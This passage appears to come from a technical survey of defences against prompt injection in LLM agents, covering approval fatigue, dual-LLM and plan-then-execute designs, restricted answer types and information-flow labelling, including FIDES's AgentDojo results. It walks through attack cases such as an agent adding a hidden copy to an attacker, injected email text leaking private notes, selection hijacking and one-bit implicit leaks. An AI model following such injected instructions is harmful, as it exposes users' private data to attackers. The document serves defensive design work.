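People pay less attention to approval prompts as they see more of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. The experiment with 1,053 testers described earlier is better evidence, because testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results in support of its automatic check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code.

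Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 user reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

One response is to ask users less often and about something more substantial. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the number of prompts. The agent can run without asking inside a sandbox, which Anthropic says cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, or the user can approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people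 examine plans more closely, though plans may also need correcting more often.

Approving a plan also has the advantage that Alice can do it before the agent reads any untrusted text, when an attacker cannot yet have influenced what she sees. If she approves a reply after the agent has read the email, the attacker may have shaped the draft.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them let through about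 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% in the other group.

The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, they had approved 133 when prompted. The experiment compared whole designs, so it doesn't show why the second group did worse, and 10.9 prompts for 18 actions is still frequent. But the results suggest that a "never" rule protects people better than an "ask" rule, which puts off the decision.

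What the prompt displays also affects whether an approver refuses an attack. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The 15 language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when trusted software displayed the actual recipients. Across all the attacks, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 98%.

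The approvers also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the full details, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The tests did not include people, who may read a detailed prompt less carefully than a model does. Even with limits on the number of requests, a simulated human approver gave in to between 45% and 60% of the attacks that relied on asking repeatedly.

An exact description of an action may still leave out what Alice needs to judge it because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, that information may not be in the action itself. For example, the wording of the email to her accountant described earlier doesn't show who supplied the new payment details. The prompt can show this only if the system has kept track of where the details came from.

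## Keeping the planner from reading the data: dual-LLM designs

A fence removes the mail tool before Alice's assistant reads a stranger's email, so the assistant cannot reply. Another approach leaves the tool in place and keeps the stranger's text away from the planner, the component that decides which tools to call. A planner that never reads the attacker's message cannot follow an instruction in it to fetch the attacker's page.

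### Fixing the plan before reading

In the simplest version, called plan-then-execute, the planner chooses the whole sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. In the ordinary agent loop, by contrast, an injection in any tool result can change what the model does next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that turns the user's request into a structured list of steps and an executor that carries them out in order.

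Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan contains two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank until the calendar has been read. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email, because that text comes from the calendar.

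The protection also depends on the executor, which can be ordinary code, a small model or a complete agent with its own loop. If it is an agent, an injection it reads during a step can make it misuse any tool it has during that step. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. Some designs let the planner revise the plan when a step fails. If the planner reads untrusted text to find out what went wrong, an injection in that text can influence the new plan.

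If an agent's tools are very general, its plan has to specify in advance the destination of any data it moves, as well as which tools to use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection that controls the arguments to those commands could still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Willison's dual-LLM pattern

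Some steps, such as summarising an email, require a language model to read the untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program:

- The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives Alice's request and can call tools. It never receives untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it. It has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes.
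- The controller is ordinary software. It stores text in variables, runs the tools and passes text to the quarantined model.

If Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes Alice's request to the planner.
2. The planner requests the latest email and names a variable for the result, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it in `$VAR1`, without showing it to the planner.
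4. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the variable's name with the email's text and sends this to the quarantined model.
6. The controller stores the answer in `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
7. The planner requests that `$VAR2` appear on Alice's screen, and the controller displays the summary.

If an attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a web page, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot fetch anything. To prevent leaks through the display, as in EchoLeak, Willison also rules out images and links to outside sites wherever a model might mix untrusted text with private data.

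The planner does not have to write the whole plan in advance, because it cannot learn a variable's contents from its name. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version in which the planner writes one line at a time and saves each result in a variable.

The separation fails if the quarantined model's answer reaches the planner as free text. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. A prompt instructs the quarantined model not to reproduce web addresses from untrusted sources or anything that looks like an instruction. The defence therefore relies on a model following its prompt while it reads hostile text, which is what prompt injection disrupts. If a vendor claims to use two models, an assessor should ask in what form the quarantined model's answer reaches the planner.

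Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets text through to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to trick the user directly, for example into copying a block of encoded text into a website.

### Three email tasks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses three email tasks to show what a planner can do without reading the mail. The system, FIDES, also labels data, as the next section explains. Its planner can pass a variable to a tool, send a quarantined model questions about it, or inspect it, which adds the contents to the planner's own context. The researchers count a tool call as safe if the planner chose it using only trusted inputs.

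| Task | Steps | What the planner learns from the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the top three emails to a colleague | Read the emails into *A*; send *A* | Nothing |
| Summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague | Read the emails into *A*; have the quarantined model summarise *A* into *B*; send *B* | Nothing |
| Create a calendar event if one of the top three emails asks for a meeting | Read the emails into *A*; have the quarantined model answer "yes" or "no" into *B*; inspect *B*; if "yes", have it extract the details into *C*; create the event from *C* | Whether there is a meeting request |

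An ordinary agent could forward the emails with the same two calls, but it would read them before choosing to send anything, so an injection in them could change the recipient. FIDES's planner chooses both the call and the recipient without reading the emails. To send a summary, the planner also needs the quarantined model, because otherwise it would have to read the emails and write the summary itself.

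The meeting task differs because the right action depends on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues express this difference formally. Let *D* be the set of possible mailboxes, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task for mailbox *d*, ignoring queries to the planner's model. A task is data independent if:

⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

This means at least one sequence works whatever the mailbox contains. "Read three emails into *A*, then send *A*" always completes the forwarding task. No single sequence always completes the meeting task, because the agent must create an event if there is a request and must not otherwise. At least one bit of information from the emails therefore has to influence what the agent does.

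The planner needs only that bit. It never reads the date or the guests' names, because the quarantined model puts them into fixed fields and the controller passes them to the calendar tool. An attacker can still choose the date and names, and can get an event added to the calendar by sending a meeting request.

Strictly speaking, the call that creates the event breaks the researchers' safety rule, because the planner has read an answer that came from untrusted text. They suggest relaxing the rule for yes-or-no answers, which are unlikely to carry an injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's own evaluation did not use this exception, so its results don't show how well the exception works.

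Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found that the right actions depended on the returned data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of banking and workplace chat tasks. Hiding that data from the planner therefore limits a mail assistant less than an agent that pays bills.

### Restricted return types

A builder can safely pass information to the planner by restricting the form it takes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can express a new instruction. The builder has to write the list in advance, because an option copied from an email would be free text.

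As with the choice of web address earlier, an answer with *n* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A rating from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| A 16-digit number | 10<sup>16</sup> | 53.2 bits |
| 200 characters, each from a set of 64 | 64<sup>200</sup> | 1,200 bits |

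Free text has no comparably small limit, because every extra character adds information. The limits for short answers also add up over repeated questions, as they did for repeated fetches. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of any list the quarantined model returns, because an attacker could otherwise encode a message in it.

A type that excludes instructions, such as a whole number, may still let secrets through. If the quarantined model has access to Alice's account number, it can return that number as its answer, and the planner may then put it into an outgoing email. The builder should therefore restrict the range of the answer as well as its type.

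Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the approach:

- The shopping agent has a quarantined model read each product review separately and return two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner uses the median ratings, so one hostile review has little effect.
- The scheduling agent receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed list of one-hour slots. The description of the meeting stays in a variable that the planner cannot read.
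- The bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the file and line numbers to examine. Another model drafts three repair plans from this information, and a judge that has read the original bug report returns only the number of the best plan.

None of the tested injections succeeded against these agents. The researchers expected this because the permitted types exclude free text. The tests therefore mainly check that the software enforces those types.

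### A valid answer can be false

Software can check that an answer is "yes" or "no", but the answer may still be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they try to prevent.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker can do with false answers. In its design, software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders before the planner receives the page. The planner can query a quarantined model about any placeholder but receives only a restricted type of answer.

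An attacker who controls those answers could make an ordinary software issue appear critical. Selection hijacking, which can occur when the planner has to choose among items written by strangers, is more serious. For example, suppose the planner has the quarantined model check whether each project in a list is the one the user described. The attacker makes the model answer "yes" for their own project, and the planner then carries out the user's task on the wrong one. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

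The design also starts a fresh context for each question to the quarantined model, so an injection in one review cannot affect how the model processes the others. An attacker has to control a substantial share of the reviews to change the overall result.

The researchers tested their design with three models on ten websites they had built. With the design, the agents completed about as many tasks as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test on a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark for web agents, no attack succeeded.

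The design worked less well on GitLab, a site for software projects, where some tasks needed free text. For example, a planner that receives only numbers and fixed choices cannot explain what new feature a user has requested. The agents recovered the lost performance when the user could approve a text answer before it reached the planner. But this approval step relies on the user recognising an attack in the text, and frequent requests could cause the approval fatigue described earlier.

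The design also fails if the software misses untrusted text. For websites that do not label such text, the researchers had a model identify the untrusted regions from the page's structure. The model missed about one in ten of the kinds of element that people had marked as untrusted on GitLab, about one in fifteen on Booking.com, and none on Reddit. Any attack in a missed region would reach the planner directly.

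### What an injection can still change

The quarantined model's answer may go to a person or another agent even if the planner never reads it. In the summary task, one hostile email could make the summary empty. If an agent summarises a web page and emails the result to a chief executive, an attacker who controls the page could turn that email into a phishing message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide private data in invisible characters, or include a new injection aimed at the recipient's agent.

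Dongol analysed a case called Untagged Dual LLM, in which the plan itself delivers private data to the attacker:

1. The agent reads Alice's private notes into a variable.
2. It reads the attacker's email into another variable.
3. It gives both to the quarantined model and requests a reply to the email.
4. It sends the reply to the attacker.

If the quarantined model ignores instructions in the email, its reply depends only on the email's ordinary content. But if the email tells the model to quote the notes and the model follows that instruction, the planned call sends the notes to the attacker. This happens even though the injection adds no tool call and the planner never reads the email. The agent is not relatively secure, because the reference agent would never reveal the notes.

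The leak is possible because the quarantined model's answer is a function *q*(*n*, *e*) of the notes *n* and the email *e*. A correct answer does not depend on the notes, but an attacker can write *e* so that the answer includes *n*. If the quarantined model receives only the email, its answer is *q*(*e*), which cannot depend on the notes.

A builder can often divide the work this way. For example, when a meeting request arrives, the quarantined model could read the email and pick the requested time from a fixed list. Ordinary software could then check Alice's calendar and insert "available" or "unavailable" into a prepared reply. The attacker would learn whether Alice is free at that time, as would anyone requesting a meeting.

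To write some replies, a model must read private notes and a stranger's email together. In that case, keeping the email from the planner does not protect the notes. The designs discussed later, which tag each value with its permitted readers, can block such a reply before it is sent.

Alice's original question about her bank message involves the same risk. The quarantined model might receive both the message and her account number to check whether the message affects her account. This is safe if the answer appears only on her screen and the display cannot load images or open links. If Alice also asks the assistant to reply to the message, the reply could contain her account number.

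### What each pattern rules out

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six design patterns. In one of them, map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer. For example, if Alice wants this month's invoices sent to her accountant, each model reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious instruction in one file can cause that file to be sent to the accountant, but it cannot affect what happens to the other files.

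Context minimisation deals with injections in the user's request, which may contain text pasted from a hostile website. In the researchers' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then removes the request from the context, so the instruction is gone when the model writes a reply from the query's results. However, the customer has already influenced the query, and the pattern does not protect the model from injections in the results.

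Removing text can also make the answer less useful. In another example, a medical chatbot summarizes the symptoms in a patient's message, sends the summary to a doctor and later explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. If the system removes the original message, the explanation cannot reflect anything the summary left out. An injection might also survive in the summary. The system could remove the summary too, but then the explanation would not respond to anything the patient wrote.

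| Pattern | Tasks it rules out | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model chooses a prepared command and never reads the result | Requests outside the list; answers that require the model to read a result | Influence the choice of command if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | Choosing the next tool according to an earlier result | Change the content passed to a planned call |
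| Map-reduce | Tasks that cannot be divided into separate, restricted answers | Cause the agent to misclassify the document that contains it |
| Dual LLM | Following new instructions found in untrusted text | Change a stored text or make a restricted answer false |
| Code-then-execute: the planner writes a program in advance | Judging partway through whether the results answer the question | Change the program's data, including values that determine which branch runs |
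| Context minimisation | Answers that depend on the removed text | Influence the query or summary made before the removal |

With code-then-execute, the planner can complete the meeting task without reading even the "yes" or "no". It writes the condition into the program, and ordinary software checks the answer when the program runs. But the email's sender still influences whether the agent creates an event.

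Every pattern that keeps untrusted text from the planner works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in that text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to follow the commands in a project's documentation, and notes that such tasks are common. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner has to read the file to work out the steps, but then an attacker who can change the file can change the steps.

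On websites, the planner also cannot list every action at the start, because many become visible only after earlier ones are taken, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). Masking avoids this problem by letting the planner read the trusted parts of each page as it goes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the dual-LLM pattern to rule out few tasks for an email and calendar assistant, because the assistant should not take new instructions from untrusted mail. Only a small share of the office tasks in AgentDojo are data-dependent, which supports this expectation.

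*The LLMbda Calculus* nevertheless argues that systems with a built-in division between two models are too rigid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a more flexible design, in which the planner chooses when to read untrusted data and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each later tool call. The design needed no human help on WASP's tasks, but none of those tasks requires the planner to act on untrusted data. For the planner to make these choices, the system has to label which data is untrusted and keep the labels accurate as the agent works.

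## Labelling data and checking where it flows

Hiding an email from the planner does not control where the agent later sends private data. In the Untagged Dual LLM case, the agent sent Alice's notes to the attacker because the system had no record that they were private. Information-flow control adds that record by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label to everything derived from it. The system then checks the labels before each action.

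### How labels combine

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the system trusts the source. Only Alice may read her account number, and it comes from her bank's records, so its label is ({Alice}, trusted). A public web page is labelled (anyone, untrusted), because anyone may read it and a stranger may have written it.

When a model or tool combines several pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part. Costa and colleagues, who built the FIDES system introduced earlier, write this operation as ⊔, called a join. For permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the two sets:

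{*A*, *B*, *C*} ⊔ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}

Only people who may read both sources may read data derived from both. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, so a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. A system can also record integrity as the set of people who may have written the data. When it combines two sources, it takes the union of their sets, because anyone who could change either source could have influenced the result.

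Labels that combine this way form a lattice, a structure that Dorothy Denning applied to secure computing in 1976. Any two labels have one least restrictive label that covers both, so the system can combine the labels of many sources in any order and end up with the same label.

| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Alice's account number | Alice | Trusted |
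| A stranger's email to Alice | Alice and the stranger | Untrusted |
| Anything derived from all three | Alice | Untrusted |

FIDES treats the user's request as public by default. If Alice types a password into it, the builder needs to give the request a stricter label.

### Alex, Priya and Marco

Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya, with a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent working alone might include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

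Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has this label:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the set, so the agent cannot send him a reply until Alex has reviewed it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The combined label would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to Marco without Alex's review.

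The check ignores the wording of the reply, so paraphrasing or encoding the figures makes no difference. But for the same reason, it would stop a reply telling Marco only that Alex is on holiday. A reply to Priya would also need review, because it might contain something from Marco's email, which Priya isn't allowed to read.

### The checking loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

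1. A tool returns a result with labels attached. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own.
2. The application adds the result to the context and joins its label to the context label, which covers everything the model has received so far.
3. The model requests a tool call. Any part of the context may have influenced the request, so the call and every argument the model wrote take the full context label.
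4. The runtime monitor compares these labels with the policy for that tool, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.
5. If the tool runs, its result takes the joined label of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have changed takes the same label.

The model is not involved in step 4. A stranger's email may cause the model to request a call, but the email cannot change the label that the monitor checks.

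Step 5 keeps labels on saved data. If the assistant writes a note after reading the stranger's email, the note is untrusted, and loading it later makes the context untrusted again, so the system has to store the label with the note.

When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can then try to finish the task another way. FIDES does not check the answer shown to the user, because its design assumes the answer is harmless. Costa and colleagues note that the loop can apply its policies to that answer too. A builder needs this check if displaying the answer can leak data, as in EchoLeak.

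### Two basic policies

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that cover most tools:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. For a call with label ℓ<sub>*f*</sub> and arguments with labels ℓ<sub>1</sub> to ℓ<sub>*n*</sub>, the integrity part of ℓ<sub>*f*</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>*n*</sub> must be "trusted".
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data to the recipients *R* may run only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

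The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from an injection because data can go only to people who are already allowed to read it, but the injection can still influence which action the agent takes. The trusted-action policy does not restrict recipients, so Alice's assistant could send her account number to her accountant at her request. Deliberately releasing data beyond its original readers in this way is called declassification, and an attacker's text cannot trigger it under the trusted-action policy.

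The builder can require that a tool satisfy both policies, or just one, before it sends data out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* lets such a tool run if it satisfies either. The table shows how the choice affects Alice's assistant.

| Context label | Requested email | Either policy is enough | Both policies required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted; readable by Alice | Account number to her accountant | Allowed | Blocked |
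| Untrusted; readable by Alice and her plumber | Reply to the plumber | Allowed | Blocked |
| Untrusted; readable by Alice | Account number to the attacker | Blocked | Blocked |

The monitor would block the original theft from Alice under both arrangements. When the model requests the attacker's page, the context already contains her account number and the attacker's message. The web address therefore gets the label ({Alice}, untrusted), whether it contains the whole number, one digit or a coded version.

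Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams, its workplace chat service, also accepts either condition. If the context is untrusted, the policy looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the permitted readers. If some members aren't permitted to read the message, the user receives a prompt that lists them. The user then has a more specific question to answer than whether to allow the agent to post.

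### Why the context label only becomes stricter

Joining two labels can add restrictions but never removes them. Once an agent has read untrusted data, it therefore cannot make any later call in that run that needs a trusted context, unless a person approves the call or the system discards the context.

Reader lists shrink quickly too. Suppose Alice's assistant reads ten emails from ten people, each addressed only to her. Only she may read all ten, so the combined label is {Alice}, and under the permitted-flow policy the assistant can't reply to any of the senders without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

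FIDES delays this by hiding restricted results in variables. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context label. If the field's label adds no restriction, the planner receives the field directly. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. With an email, for example, the planner might receive the date, which the mail server generates, but not the sender's text.

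Each variable keeps its own label when the planner passes it to a tool, so the call and the recipient can remain trusted even though the message body is untrusted. A policy for the mail tool can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted body, which allows a stranger's words in the email without letting them determine who receives it.

The context label rises when the planner opens a variable. Costa and colleagues add an answer's type to its label so that a policy can make the exception mentioned earlier, treating yes-or-no answers differently from free text.

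*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The original design hid everything on the screen from the planner, so the researchers let the planner check yes-or-no variables. They point out that a planner could learn everything in a hidden variable by questioning it repeatedly, so they capped the number of calls in a run.

### The 2025 AgentDojo experiment

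Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting. The injected text included the names of the agent's tools and instructions on which calls to make.

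The researchers compared FIDES with a basic planner, which reads every tool result directly. They corrected AgentDojo's automatic scoring by hand, and the table gives the corrected number of successful injections. The completion rates come from separate runs without attacks.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful injections | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
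| Basic planner | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic planner | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables stopped most attacks, but 21 still succeeded because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With a much simpler defence, in which the model starts by discarding the tools it does not expect to need, 20 succeeded, and only the policy checks stopped every attack.

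That zero means no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers excluded all three. Across the experiment, they excluded attacks whose tool calls the monitor had blocked, and actions that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message that contained no web address and revealed nothing private. They also excluded attacks that only altered the text of an answer, which means an attacker could still distort a summary.

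The researchers also chose the labels knowing where the attacks would appear, which a builder wouldn't know in real use. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. Every attack therefore arrived in a field already marked untrusted. The experiment is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it doesn't test whether a builder can label a real mailbox correctly.

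### What the checks cost

With the basic planner, the checks roughly halved task completion in the workspace setting and cut it by more than 60 percentage points in banking. With FIDES, turning the checks on lowered completion by only 4.5 points in workspace and 12.5 in banking. But the loss is much larger for a builder who starts with an unprotected agent, which completed 98.8% of banking tasks, compared with 52.5% for FIDES with the checks on.

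Travel was the exception. Many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so the basic planner lost nothing, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables.

Some failures were intended, because the policy blocks banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. GPT-4o caused others by mixing up variable names or making unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels even though the user had named the channel, and the list made the context untrusted. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

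One of the successes was accidental. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the amounts, which had a trusted label, but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, and the monitor allowed this because the context was still trusted. A stranger who can choose the amount of a payment can therefore influence a decision like this without writing any text. Builders should not treat a field as trusted just because it is too short to hold an instruction.

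### Newer results

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2026 with newer models. Several of FIDES's developers worked on the paper, so it is not an independent replication. The paper argues that earlier studies made protected agents look worse than they were. Those studies counted a task as failed if a protected agent needed human approval, but compared the result with an unprotected agent that could take any action.

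In the new study, the ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action, as many commercial agents do, while the agents with labels needed it only when a call failed a policy check. The table gives the results with GPT-5, the newest model tested. The last column is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
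|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, the more flexible planner design described earlier, completed about as many tasks without human help as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. It runs on top of FIDES and uses the same enforcement, but its planner receives the current context label and each tool's policy, and must explain why it needs a variable's contents before opening it. The planner can then avoid unnecessary reads that would block later steps.

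When a user endorses untrusted data, Prudentia relabels the data as trusted, so endorsing an email that lists ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. But if the user doesn't notice an injection in the email, Prudentia treats the injected text as trusted too. A careless endorsement can therefore do more harm than careless approval of a single tool call.

Prudentia's gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. It also uses more text and steps. An average workspace task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents with Prudentia, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 1.0 cent for the ordinary agent with labels.

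The researchers measured these AgentDojo rates without attacks. They assumed that a user would approve every call in a task the agent completed and reject any consequential call caused by an injection. The evidence on approval fatigue described earlier makes the second assumption doubtful. But fewer prompts may help people examine the ones that remain, and a call that passes the monitor's checks does not depend on their attention.

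### Removing unnecessary labels

Joining the labels of everything in the context assumes that every input affected the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on recorded model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects. In these calls, a program inserts values such as a question and a document into a prompt. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted values had no visible effect on the output. The assumption was therefore right for most inputs, but an unnecessary label can spread through all the later steps.

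Sightline estimates which inputs the model used. It runs the recorded call through a model once and measures attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. A classifier trained on labelled examples then separates inputs the model used from those it only attended to. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it should, on average, miss no more than a chosen share of the inputs the model used.

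With a target miss rate of 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Analysing each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. In a test of an agent with information-flow control, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack call got past the integrity policy.

This replaces a fixed rule with a statistical one. Xu and colleagues proved that an input can determine the output even if the model gives it little attention, so a weak signal never shows that dropping a label is safe. The 1% limit is also an average that holds when new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker has no reason to send similar calls and may search for inputs whose influence Sightline misses.

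Costa and colleagues describe a more cautious method from earlier research. The system looks for a smaller set of messages that should be enough to produce a similar response, then has the model generate the response again from those messages alone. The new response takes only the labels of those messages. An attacker's email that the system left out cannot supply any text to the new response, but the extra analysis and generation take time.

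### What explicit secrecy guarantees

FIDES's checking loop can guarantee a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, written *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that:

*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> ⇒ *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

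If the system makes the same calls on both versions, all the public data must be the same. Posting Alice's account number on a public page breaks this rule, because a different number would produce a different page.

The rule holds the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover implicit flows. In a version of the earlier weather example, FIDES has stored the public pages for Leeds and York in variables. An injection makes the planner choose which page to send the attacker based on the last digit of Alice's account number. Sending either page has the same effect whatever the number is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy even though the choice of page leaks one bit.

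The permitted-flow policy allows this message because the weather page has a public label. If the model had written "Leeds" itself, the word would have taken the context's private label, and the monitor would have blocked the message. The trusted-action policy would block the message as it stands, because the context contains the attacker's text. A builder can therefore close this leak by requiring messages to satisfy both policies instead of either one.

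Noninterference would rule out implicit flows as well. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because in practice it would stop the agent from making any publicly visible call after reading anything private. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise as FIDES by not ruling out implicit flows.

The guarantee also excludes timing and the size of network messages. An attacker who can measure the delay before a reply may learn something about the data the agent processed, even if the reply has the correct label.

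Wrong labels are a more ordinary problem. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, so the label is too strict if someone has shared the email more widely. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might change a document's label from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The monitor would still apply its policy exactly, but the protection would be only as reliable as the classifier.

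Labels can also be lost between sessions or agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark of thirteen families of information flow, along with cases where data influences a decision without being copied. It criticises FIDES for treating a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence without examining the model's reasoning. The objection is fair if the aim is to reconstruct how an attack spread, but errors on the side of caution are less of a problem for a monitor that has to prevent leaks.

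### Labels in GitHub's server

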